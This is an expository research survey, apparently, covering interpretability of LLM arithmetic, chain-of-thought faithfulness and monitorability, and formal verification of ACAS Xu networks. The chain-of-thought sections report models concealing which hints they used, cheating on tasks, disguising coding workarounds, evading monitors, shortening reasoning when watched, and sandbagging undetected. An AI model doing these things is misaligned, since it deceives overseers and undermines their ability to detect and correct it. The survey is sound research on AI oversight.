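Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took a third approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tracing individual sums through the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" stand in for its neurons. A neuron often responds to many unrelated things, whereas a feature is more likely to have one meaning that people can recognise. The researchers then mapped which features influenced which others as the model answered a question.

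For 36 + 59, the map shows two main paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to another for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95.

This method needs no carrying. The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate can be off by up to four in either direction without changing the answer. If it were off by six, the model's answer would presumably be wrong by exactly ten.

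The Anthropic team checked the map by changing the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit didn't change, and the last digit was 8, as it would be for 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, so the map isn't precise enough to predict every result.

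The last-digit feature was also active in text that has little to do with written arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year of publication. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the model was in effect computing 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model has learned a reusable piece of arithmetic, since it is very unlikely to have memorised a separate fact for every journal.

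When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method in school textbooks, and the map for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to add through a separate process. (Tests of whether a model's written reasoning matches its procedure come in the next section.)

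### How much each account explains

The studies report how complete their explanations are in different ways:

| Study | System | Procedure | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer network, modulo 113 | Five frequencies and trigonometric identities | 95% of the variation in output scores |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Many partial rules | 96% of performance from the selected parts; 91% of important neurons match a rule |
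| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Helices combined by the Clock | About 75% of performance with fitted values |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | An estimate of size plus the last digit | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts of all kinds |

These figures can't be ranked. The 96% shows that the team found the right parts of Llama3-8B, but it would be just as high if their description of those parts were wrong. The 75% comes from a tougher test, which replaces the model's own values with values given by the researchers' description. Lindsey and colleagues' figure is a judgment about their whole method, and they say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

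The small network is also the only one whose explanation covers nearly everything that affects the answer. The language models in these studies date from 2021 to 2024, and all are far less capable than current ones. These results don't show whether a larger model would use a cleaner method or a greater number of overlapping ones.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small neural networks to prove that the networks reach a certain accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

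The simplest way to prove a network's exact accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. This requires no understanding of how the network works. But even this simple task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and each additional number in the list multiplies the total by 64.

The team therefore looked at how the networks work. The networks attend much more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy whatever they attend to. The way attention blends inputs in such a simple network allows a shorter proof. To prove that the network is right on 3, 17, 40, 22, it is enough to prove it right on every list where 40 is the largest number, 22 is the last, and the remaining places use at most one other number from the original list. So the proof has to cover only lists with at most three different numbers.

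Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. These are the average guarantees for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation and check fewer cases | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for tracking shared causes | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

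The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes sixteen times less computation again, but its guaranteed accuracy is another 25 points lower, even though the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10. Tracking that both parts depend on the same y rules out this impossible case. A method based on this idea raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the study that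 understanding a network makes a proof better as well as shorter.

Compact proofs also give researchers a way to grade explanations, which is partly why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one should give a shorter proof, while a vague explanation that sounds right would give neither.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the approach to networks that use the Pizza. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the network's main layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

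∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full turn, k now includes the factor 2π/59, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up their areas, as students do when they first learn integration. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs.

Because the error of such a sum has a known limit, the team could bound the layer's error without trying every input. They set a modest target, counting a bound as meaningful if the error was smaller than the quantity being approximated. The bound supports their explanation of the layer but doesn't prove that the whole network adds correctly.

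### Proving an ordinary adder correct

For column addition, the proof is short and the guarantee is 100%. Suppose column i contains the digits xᵢ and yᵢ and receives a carry cᵢ. The procedure writes down a digit sᵢ and passes on a carry so that

xᵢ + yᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 10cᵢ₊₁.

Each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry has two, so anyone can check all 200 cases. In 36 + 59, the first column gives 6 + 9 + 0 = 5 + 10 and the second gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If we multiply the equation for column i by 10ⁱ and add up all the columns, every carry between columns appears once on each side and cancels. The first carry is zero and the last becomes the leading digit of the answer, which leaves the two original numbers on one side and their sum on the other.

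Those 200 checks cover numbers of any length. Addition modulo 113 needs only one more step, which is to subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. One subtraction is always enough because two numbers below 113 add up to at most 224.

The proof is easy because people designed the procedure in columns that all work the same way and affect each other only through the carry. Training doesn't require a network to divide its work so neatly. Even when people can describe what a network does, the description is approximate, and small errors in different parts could in principle add up. Gross and colleagues simplified three of a network's components separately. Each simplification had a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation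 of why the errors don't build up.

People can sometimes verify a network without understanding it. Running Nanda and colleagues' network on all 12,769 input pairs would take a moment and show whether it is always right. Kantamneni and Tegmark did much the same for two-digit addition. Their accuracy figure of 98.0% for Llama3.1-8B is exact for the prompt they used, but it doesn't cover differently worded questions or three-digit numbers. Verification tools, such as those used on aircraft collision avoidance, avoid testing inputs one at a time, but most work from a network's architecture rather than an account of what it learned.

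So far, proofs based on such an account cover only very small networks. Gross and colleagues' transformers have a single layer and lack the ordinary neurons that do most of the arithmetic in GPT-J. Yip and colleagues added one layer of those neurons, whereas GPT-J has 28. Researchers have traced computations in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the resulting maps are hypotheses about particular prompts, and a proof would have to cover every prompt.

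Another option is to make the network easier to understand from the start. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds the circular geometry into a network for addition modulo 113 to try to skip the memorising stage. People specify how the network represents numbers, and training determines the rest. This requires knowing the right representation in advance, and researchers know it for addition but not for most of what language models learn.

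A language model that can run code can add more easily by writing the sum as a line of Python, which an ordinary adder computes. The proof then covers the calculation, but the model must still recognise that it should add the numbers and copy them correctly.

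## Chain of thought: whether the written reasoning shows the procedure used

A chain of thought may record steps the model needed, or it may describe a standard method that the model did not use. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying a one, but the model had used a different method. The network that writes the text also does a great deal of calculation internally, so its answer may hardly depend on the text. By contrast, when Python runs code that a model has written, changing a line changes what Python calculates.

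Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought in a model or dataset and estimated that 244 of them present the technique as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Step-by-step prompts and executed programs

The first chains of thought came from hand-specified prompts. Researchers found that a language model solved more problems if the prompt told it to think step by step or showed it a few worked solutions. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, explain that the model can then break a problem into smaller ones and use the text it has already written to help solve the rest. A model told to think step by step still chooses the steps itself. Reasoning models have since learned to write such steps without being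 asked.

People can specify more of the procedure by having the model write a program and then running it. Suppose a train ticket costs £14.50, children pay half, and two adults travel with three children. In a chain of thought, the model writes that the adults pay £29 and the children £21.75, and the network itself has to get each number right. When the model writes a program instead, it writes `2 * 14.50 + 3 * 14.50 / 2`, and Python returns 50.75. If the model leaves out the division by two, a reader who spots the omission in the program knows that the answer is wrong and why.

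The model still chooses the formula. If it had already guessed the total, it could write a program that only prints 50.75. Python would run that program correctly, but the program wouldn't show how the model reached the total.

Researchers can check for the same problem in ordinary text by altering a reasoning step and seeing whether the answer changes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that if the answer rarely changes, the model is less likely to have used the written reasoning to reach it.

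### Planted hints

Another approach is to add a hint at the answer to the prompt, as Anthropic did with multiple-choice questions in experiments published in 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes several of these hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and that the answer was A, and left it to decide whether to use this information. Other prompts included made-up data about the question, a grading function that accepted only A, or a remark that a Stanford professor favoured A. If the hint changed the model's answer, the model had presumably used it, and the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged this in its reasoning.

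A changed answer is imperfect evidence, since a model asked the same question twice may answer differently. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, allow for this by comparing success rates. If a model is right with probability p₀ without the hint and p₁ with it, then the hint accounts for at least

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of its correct answers when the hint is there. With rates of 20% and 80%, that is 75%. If the reasoning credits the hint in only 30% of those correct answers, it reveals the hint's influence 0.30/0.75 = 40% as often as it should at a minimum.

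Anthropic found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints it used. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8%. It suggests that the difference may come from its more explicit hints, changes to the model between the tests, or a judge that accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment. So the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers run the test. In both tests, R1 failed to mention at least a quarter of the hints that had influenced its answers.

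The figures cover only cases where someone planted a hint and the model used it, so they don't show that between a quarter and three-fifths of R1's reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test also confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network does many things at once, and an account a few sentences long has to leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. With a larger budget for answering, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

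This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie, but some omissions matter more than others. For example, a reader deciding whether to trust an answer would want to know that it came from a professor's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on questions with no planted hint.

### Harder clues

METR objected that Anthropic's hints were too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so we have little reason to expect the hint to appear in the text. METR first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then switched to hard mathematics questions with whole-number answers, which a model can't easily guess, and kept only those the model got wrong in all ten attempts.

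They also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a note on a code change gives the expected answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, but a model will struggle to work that out without counting. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer when it had to respond immediately.

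The team examined 21,272 attempts that used clues a model couldn't work out without writing. They found only three in which the model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result relies on a looser definition of faithfulness than Anthropic's, which accepts reasoning that either mentions the clue or shows every major step from the clue to the answer. When METR checked only whether the model mentioned the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. In METR's illustration of the looser definition, a model claims to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This counts as faithful because the full calculation is shown, even though a reader would get the wrong idea of where it came from.

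METR thinks safety depends most on whether a reader can tell what the model did. To test this, it gave o3 the question, the model's reasoning and its answer, but not the prompt, and asked whether the model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the attempts that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that a model could use with little or no reasoning, perhaps because the model then answered a very hard problem without a proper derivation.

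The test may have been a little too easy for o3. The attempts with clues used questions the model always failed without help, while the others used questions it could sometimes solve, so a question's difficulty gave some indication of whether the attempt included a clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time until METR wrote an unusual prompt that made it use them, and that prompt could also have made it mention them more often. METR tried to counter this by having specialists spend 119 hours on prompts designed to hide the reasoning, and its results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

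Newer models also respond differently to simple and complex hints. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires…*, a 2026 replication of related work on Google's Gemini models, compared how often models followed a hint while concealing it with how often they gave the same answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5 with simple hints, and was generally close to zero with complex ones.

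### Why hard tasks leave a written record

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues gave a general reason to expect this. In an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a word and reads it back. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last must therefore pass through the text. They call this the "necessity to think out loud".

When a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a task, the text must contain some of the information it uses, but not necessarily all of it. In principle, the model could also give ordinary words private meanings that no reader could work out. Korbak and colleagues consider this unlikely in current models, because these models learn human language first and tend to keep using it normally.

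Models also often write down reasoning when they don't need to, which the paper calls propensity. This has been useful in practice, for example when models wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. But propensity offers much weaker protection, because a model could stop writing down this reasoning without getting worse at the task. An incriminating chain of thought is therefore good evidence of misbehaviour, but an innocent one is good evidence of safety only if the model would have had to write out its reasoning to misbehave.

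According to the paper, this opportunity is fragile. More reinforcement learning could move the text away from readable language, as the mixture of English and Chinese in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning suggests. Training against undesirable reasoning text can make the text less informative, because the model may stop writing such text without changing what it does. New architectures could also let models do more of their reasoning internally.

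### Measuring what a monitor can learn

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. This standard is more practical than faithfulness, because the text can leave a lot out and still contain enough for the monitor to predict those properties.

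The company built 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them. Some add something like a hint and test whether the monitor can detect its influence. Others use problems that have only a few possible solutions and ask which one the model followed. A third group asks the monitor to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, scores the monitor by

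(true positive rate) × (true negative rate).

A monitor that flags everything catches all the misbehaviour but also flags every harmless case, so it scores 0. By this measure, METR's clue detector would score about 0.993 × 0.962 = 0.96.

Most of the leading reasoning models in late 2025 were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning made monitoring easier. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped, particularly if the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply. However, scores were very low on one evaluation, which tested whether models tell users what they want to hear.

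These evaluations also tested the effect of reinforcement learning, which favours text that helps the model get the answer right but does not directly reward mentioning a hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than other models, and suggested that rule-based rewards may be the reason. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs couldn't rule out a decline at larger scales.

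### GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Astra's chains of thought were also empty or almost empty more often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several environments.

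In other environments the written reasoning was long enough but still uninformative. When a health question included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the grounds given in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor given only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol on this test, while one given only the reasoning did worse. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to present a workaround as normal program structure, whereas Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. This makes the reasoning harder to interpret, though OpenAI doesn't take it as evidence of deliberate concealment.

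OpenAI found that Astra can now complete far more tasks with no chain of thought, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, and this may be the most important change. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold. The argument from necessity still applies to tasks beyond that length, but there are now fewer of them.

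Astra was also better at evading monitors when OpenAI told it to. Just telling it that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which sometimes let it escape notice. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion is probably limited to tasks that need little or no written reasoning. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but in OpenAI's alignment evaluations it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

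Other developers report milder versions of the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though the model's reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

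### Reasoning in vectors

Astra still writes chains of thought, though outsiders can't see the reasoning state it carried between turns on ARC-AGI-3. Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without words.

An ordinary language model produces each word by turning the text so far into a hidden state, a vector that often contains thousands of numbers, and then using this vector to choose a word. Only the word goes back into the first layer. A choice among 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits of information, so the first layer receives very little of the information in the vector.

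Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the choice of word and feeds the vector back in. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the process as

hₜ = F(question, e₁, …, eₜ), eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ),

where F is the network, hₜ is the hidden state at step t, and eₜ₊₁ is the next input. The function g either leaves the vector as it is or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to words and writes its answer. Coconut learns to do this from written solutions, in which training gradually replaces parts of the text with vectors. A related method, CODI, trains a model to compress its written reasoning into vectors.

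*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess model, explains that a vector can in principle represent several possible next steps at once, because it doesn't have to stand for a single word. In a written chain, the model has to select one step, which may only later turn out to be wrong.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, add internal reasoning by passing the hidden state through the same layers several times before producing each word. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally goes through them four times, which gives it the depth of a 192-layer network without extra weights. It still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one word and the next.

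### Accuracy at equal computation

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that, in theory, internal reasoning is more efficient than a written chain on problems that a model can split into parts and work on simultaneously, since a written chain has to proceed one word at a time. In route-finding, for example, a looped network could in principle extend every route at once on each pass, while a written search lists the towns one after another.

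Wang and colleagues ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. On most tasks, accuracy was about the same at all three settings, although eight loops take about twice as much computation per word as four. The models run four loops by default, so they may not have learned to use more.

A fair comparison between looping and written reasoning would hold total computation fixed. With four loops, each word takes roughly four times as much computation as in an ordinary model with the same layers, so the ordinary model should be allowed to write about four times as many words. Wang and colleagues instead matched looped and ordinary models by size or depth. That suits their question about monitorability, but it can't show which kind of reasoning is more accurate for the same amount of computation.

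A larger model does more calculation inside the network for each word, but a smaller one can make up for this by writing more. OpenAI tested this trade-off by training models of different sizes, over a hundredfold range of pretraining computation, and then giving them all reinforcement learning on the same problems. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it took more computation to run. The larger model would have been slightly more capable if it had used that extra computation to reason for longer.

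OpenAI calls this disadvantage a monitorability tax. In these tests, internal calculation was slightly more accurate at equal computation, but written reasoning had a larger advantage in monitorability. OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so the amount of the tax is uncertain.

### What a reader loses

A reader of Coconut's reasoning would have only a list of numbers and a final answer, with no written step to mark as wrong and no mention of the professor. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) notes that the intermediate states no longer correspond to explanations that people can read. Researchers could train probes on the vectors, as they did with AlphaZero, but they would have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas anyone can notice something unexpected in a paragraph of English.

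The vectors don't remove the problem of faithfulness either. *The Weight of Silence* argues that in its chess model the weights matter more than the vectors. Even someone who learned to decode the vectors might find, as with text, that the model had done the computation elsewhere.

Looped models still write out their reasoning as text, so the loss of monitorability is more gradual. Wang and colleagues told the smaller Ouro model to conceal a hint it had received. When they increased the number of loops from four to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although the two groups also differed in their training.

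This matters for Astra because press reports, including Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms…* (2026), described it as a looped model, and several safety experts feared that other companies would take the idea further. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the design, but it is quite confident that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its own reasoning text. Architecture may still have helped Astra do more reasoning without writing it out.

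OpenAI's later research suggests that architecture is only part of the explanation. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that it predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. These abilities are indirect measures of monitorability, but *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and what models can do without writing out their reasoning. If this pattern continues, ordinary progress in pretraining will make models harder to monitor even if no developer adopts loops.

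### Training for informative reasoning

Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which is roughly how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. The method needs no labels or monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative during earlier training. In models without that problem, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and gave the reasoning more influence on the answer.

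However, written reasoning can help a reader predict an answer without explaining it. The grounds Astra gave for its health answers looked independent and would also help a reader predict those answers, but they concealed the patient's influence. A model could therefore score well on mutual information while leaving out why it preferred one answer to another. The text's added influence on the answer is more encouraging, because it suggests that the model partly relied on the text to reach its answer.

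Outsiders also need to be able to check such claims. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified third parties access to the full reasoning text and details of the architecture. They also want developers to publish measures of how readable and faithful the text is, how much misbehaviour a monitor misses, and how much reading the text adds to watching the model's actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported on every item, but no single company has reported on all of them. Many of the published results come from private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

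## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

A proof about a neural network can cover every input in a stated range, even if nobody understands how the network works, whereas a chain of thought shows only what a model wrote on one occasion. Much of the research on such proofs uses one example, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Engineers have built collision avoidance systems with written rules, with a table of computed advice, and with neural networks that imitate the table.

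### Written rules and computed advice

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, independently of air traffic control. One version, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. Its logic consists of hand-specified rules that an engineer can read and change. A central rule divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to get the time left before they would meet, then compares that time with a threshold. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left, so a threshold of 35 seconds would trigger an alert.

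For the newer ACAS X family, engineers specify the problem and a computer works out the advice. They describe the possible situations, how likely each situation is to lead to another after each piece of advice, and how bad each outcome would be. The computer then finds the expected cost of giving advice a in situation s:

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the minimum is the cost of the best advice a′ from then on. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1. If there is a 1 in 5,000 risk of collision that an alert would remove, not alerting has an expected cost of 2, so the system alerts. If the risk is 1 in 20,000, the expected cost is 0.5, so the system does not alert.

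This advice is the solution to a problem that people specified, rather than something written by hand or learned from examples. Its quality therefore depends on how good their model and chosen penalties are. Engineers can look up any entry in the resulting table, but explaining that entry requires the model and millions of other entries.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) says that ACAS X aims to reduce midair collisions further with as few unnecessary alerts as possible. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) simulated 1.5 million encounters with ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which can advise turns. About 1.5 encounters in 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision, and the system gave an alert in 55% of all encounters. The tests did not include TCAS II, so they can't show whether the computed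 advice was safer than its hand-written rules or caused fewer false alarms. They also don't separate necessary alerts from unnecessary ones.

### Networks in place of the table

The ACAS Xu calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Engineers thinned these to about 2 GB, which was still too much for the older computers already certified for aircraft. Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores. To make it faster, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

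Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. Julian and colleagues compared the networks with a revised table over 10 million simulated encounters:

| | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
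| Near mid-air collisions | 1,472 | 1,846 | 1,451 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Encounters where the advised turn changed direction | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Encounters where an alert stopped and restarted | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The final networks did about as well as the table overall. The table contained a penalty for ending an alert too early, which made the scores jump suddenly, and the networks reproduced these jumps poorly. They improved partly because the team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards with an ordinary formula.

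It is less clear how closely the networks copy the table's advice. The original large network agreed with the table in 90–94% of the situations where the table advised a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) tested five of the small networks and found agreement in only 57–70% of such situations. But Julian's table covered 120 million situations and Boniol's five tables cover about 450 million, so the networks may have learned from a different version than the one Boniol and colleagues compared them with.

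Boniol and colleagues also found a way to shrink the tables without changing any advice. They used binary decision diagrams, which represent a table as a tree of yes-or-no questions about the situation and store repeated parts of the tree only once. The five diagrams take up about 12 MB in total, compared with 944 MB for each original table, and in tests on a desktop computer they ran faster on average than the networks. Saving memory therefore no longer requires a neural network when there is a single intruder. The diagrams can't yet handle several intruders at once, because the system then has to combine the scores for each piece of advice, and the diagrams keep only the best advice.

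### How a solver handles a network

The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum x of the values in the previous layer and outputs max(0, x). If x is positive, the unit is on and outputs x; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once a solver has fixed which units are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input satisfies a set of limits. The problem is hard because each unit could be on or off, so the solver may have to consider many combinations.

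Katz and colleagues use a small network with one input and two units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so looking at them separately shows only that y is at most 2. To get a better answer, we can split the problem into cases:

- If the first unit is on and the second is off, y = x, which is at most 1.
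- If the first is off and the second is on, y = −x, which is also at most 1.
- If both are on or both are off, x has to be 0, so y is 0.

No case allows y to exceed 1.5, so the property holds for every x in the range, including all the values that nobody tested.

Two units give four cases, but the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

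The solver, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the cases by letting units break the rule temporarily and then repairing them. Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.5. Reluplex sets both y and the first unit's output to 0.5. The unit's input is still 0, which breaks the rule, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. That makes x equal to 0.5 and gives the second unit an input of −0.5 and an output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found, without splitting into cases, that y can reach 0.5.

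Reluplex splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value. If x were between 0.2 and 1, for example, the first unit would always be on and the second always off. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. These are six of them:

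| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never scores worse than a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
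| If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample was a real fault, since the network disagreed with the table there, and the team planned to retrain it.

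Solvers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 combinations of these properties and networks, with a time limit of about two minutes each. Three tools settled all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

### Safety over a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, so proving one may show little about safety. For example, the formal version of the property about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They are less than a second from meeting, and a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on the advice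 given in the preceding minute.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. If the system isn't safe under these conditions, it is unlikely to be safe in real ones.

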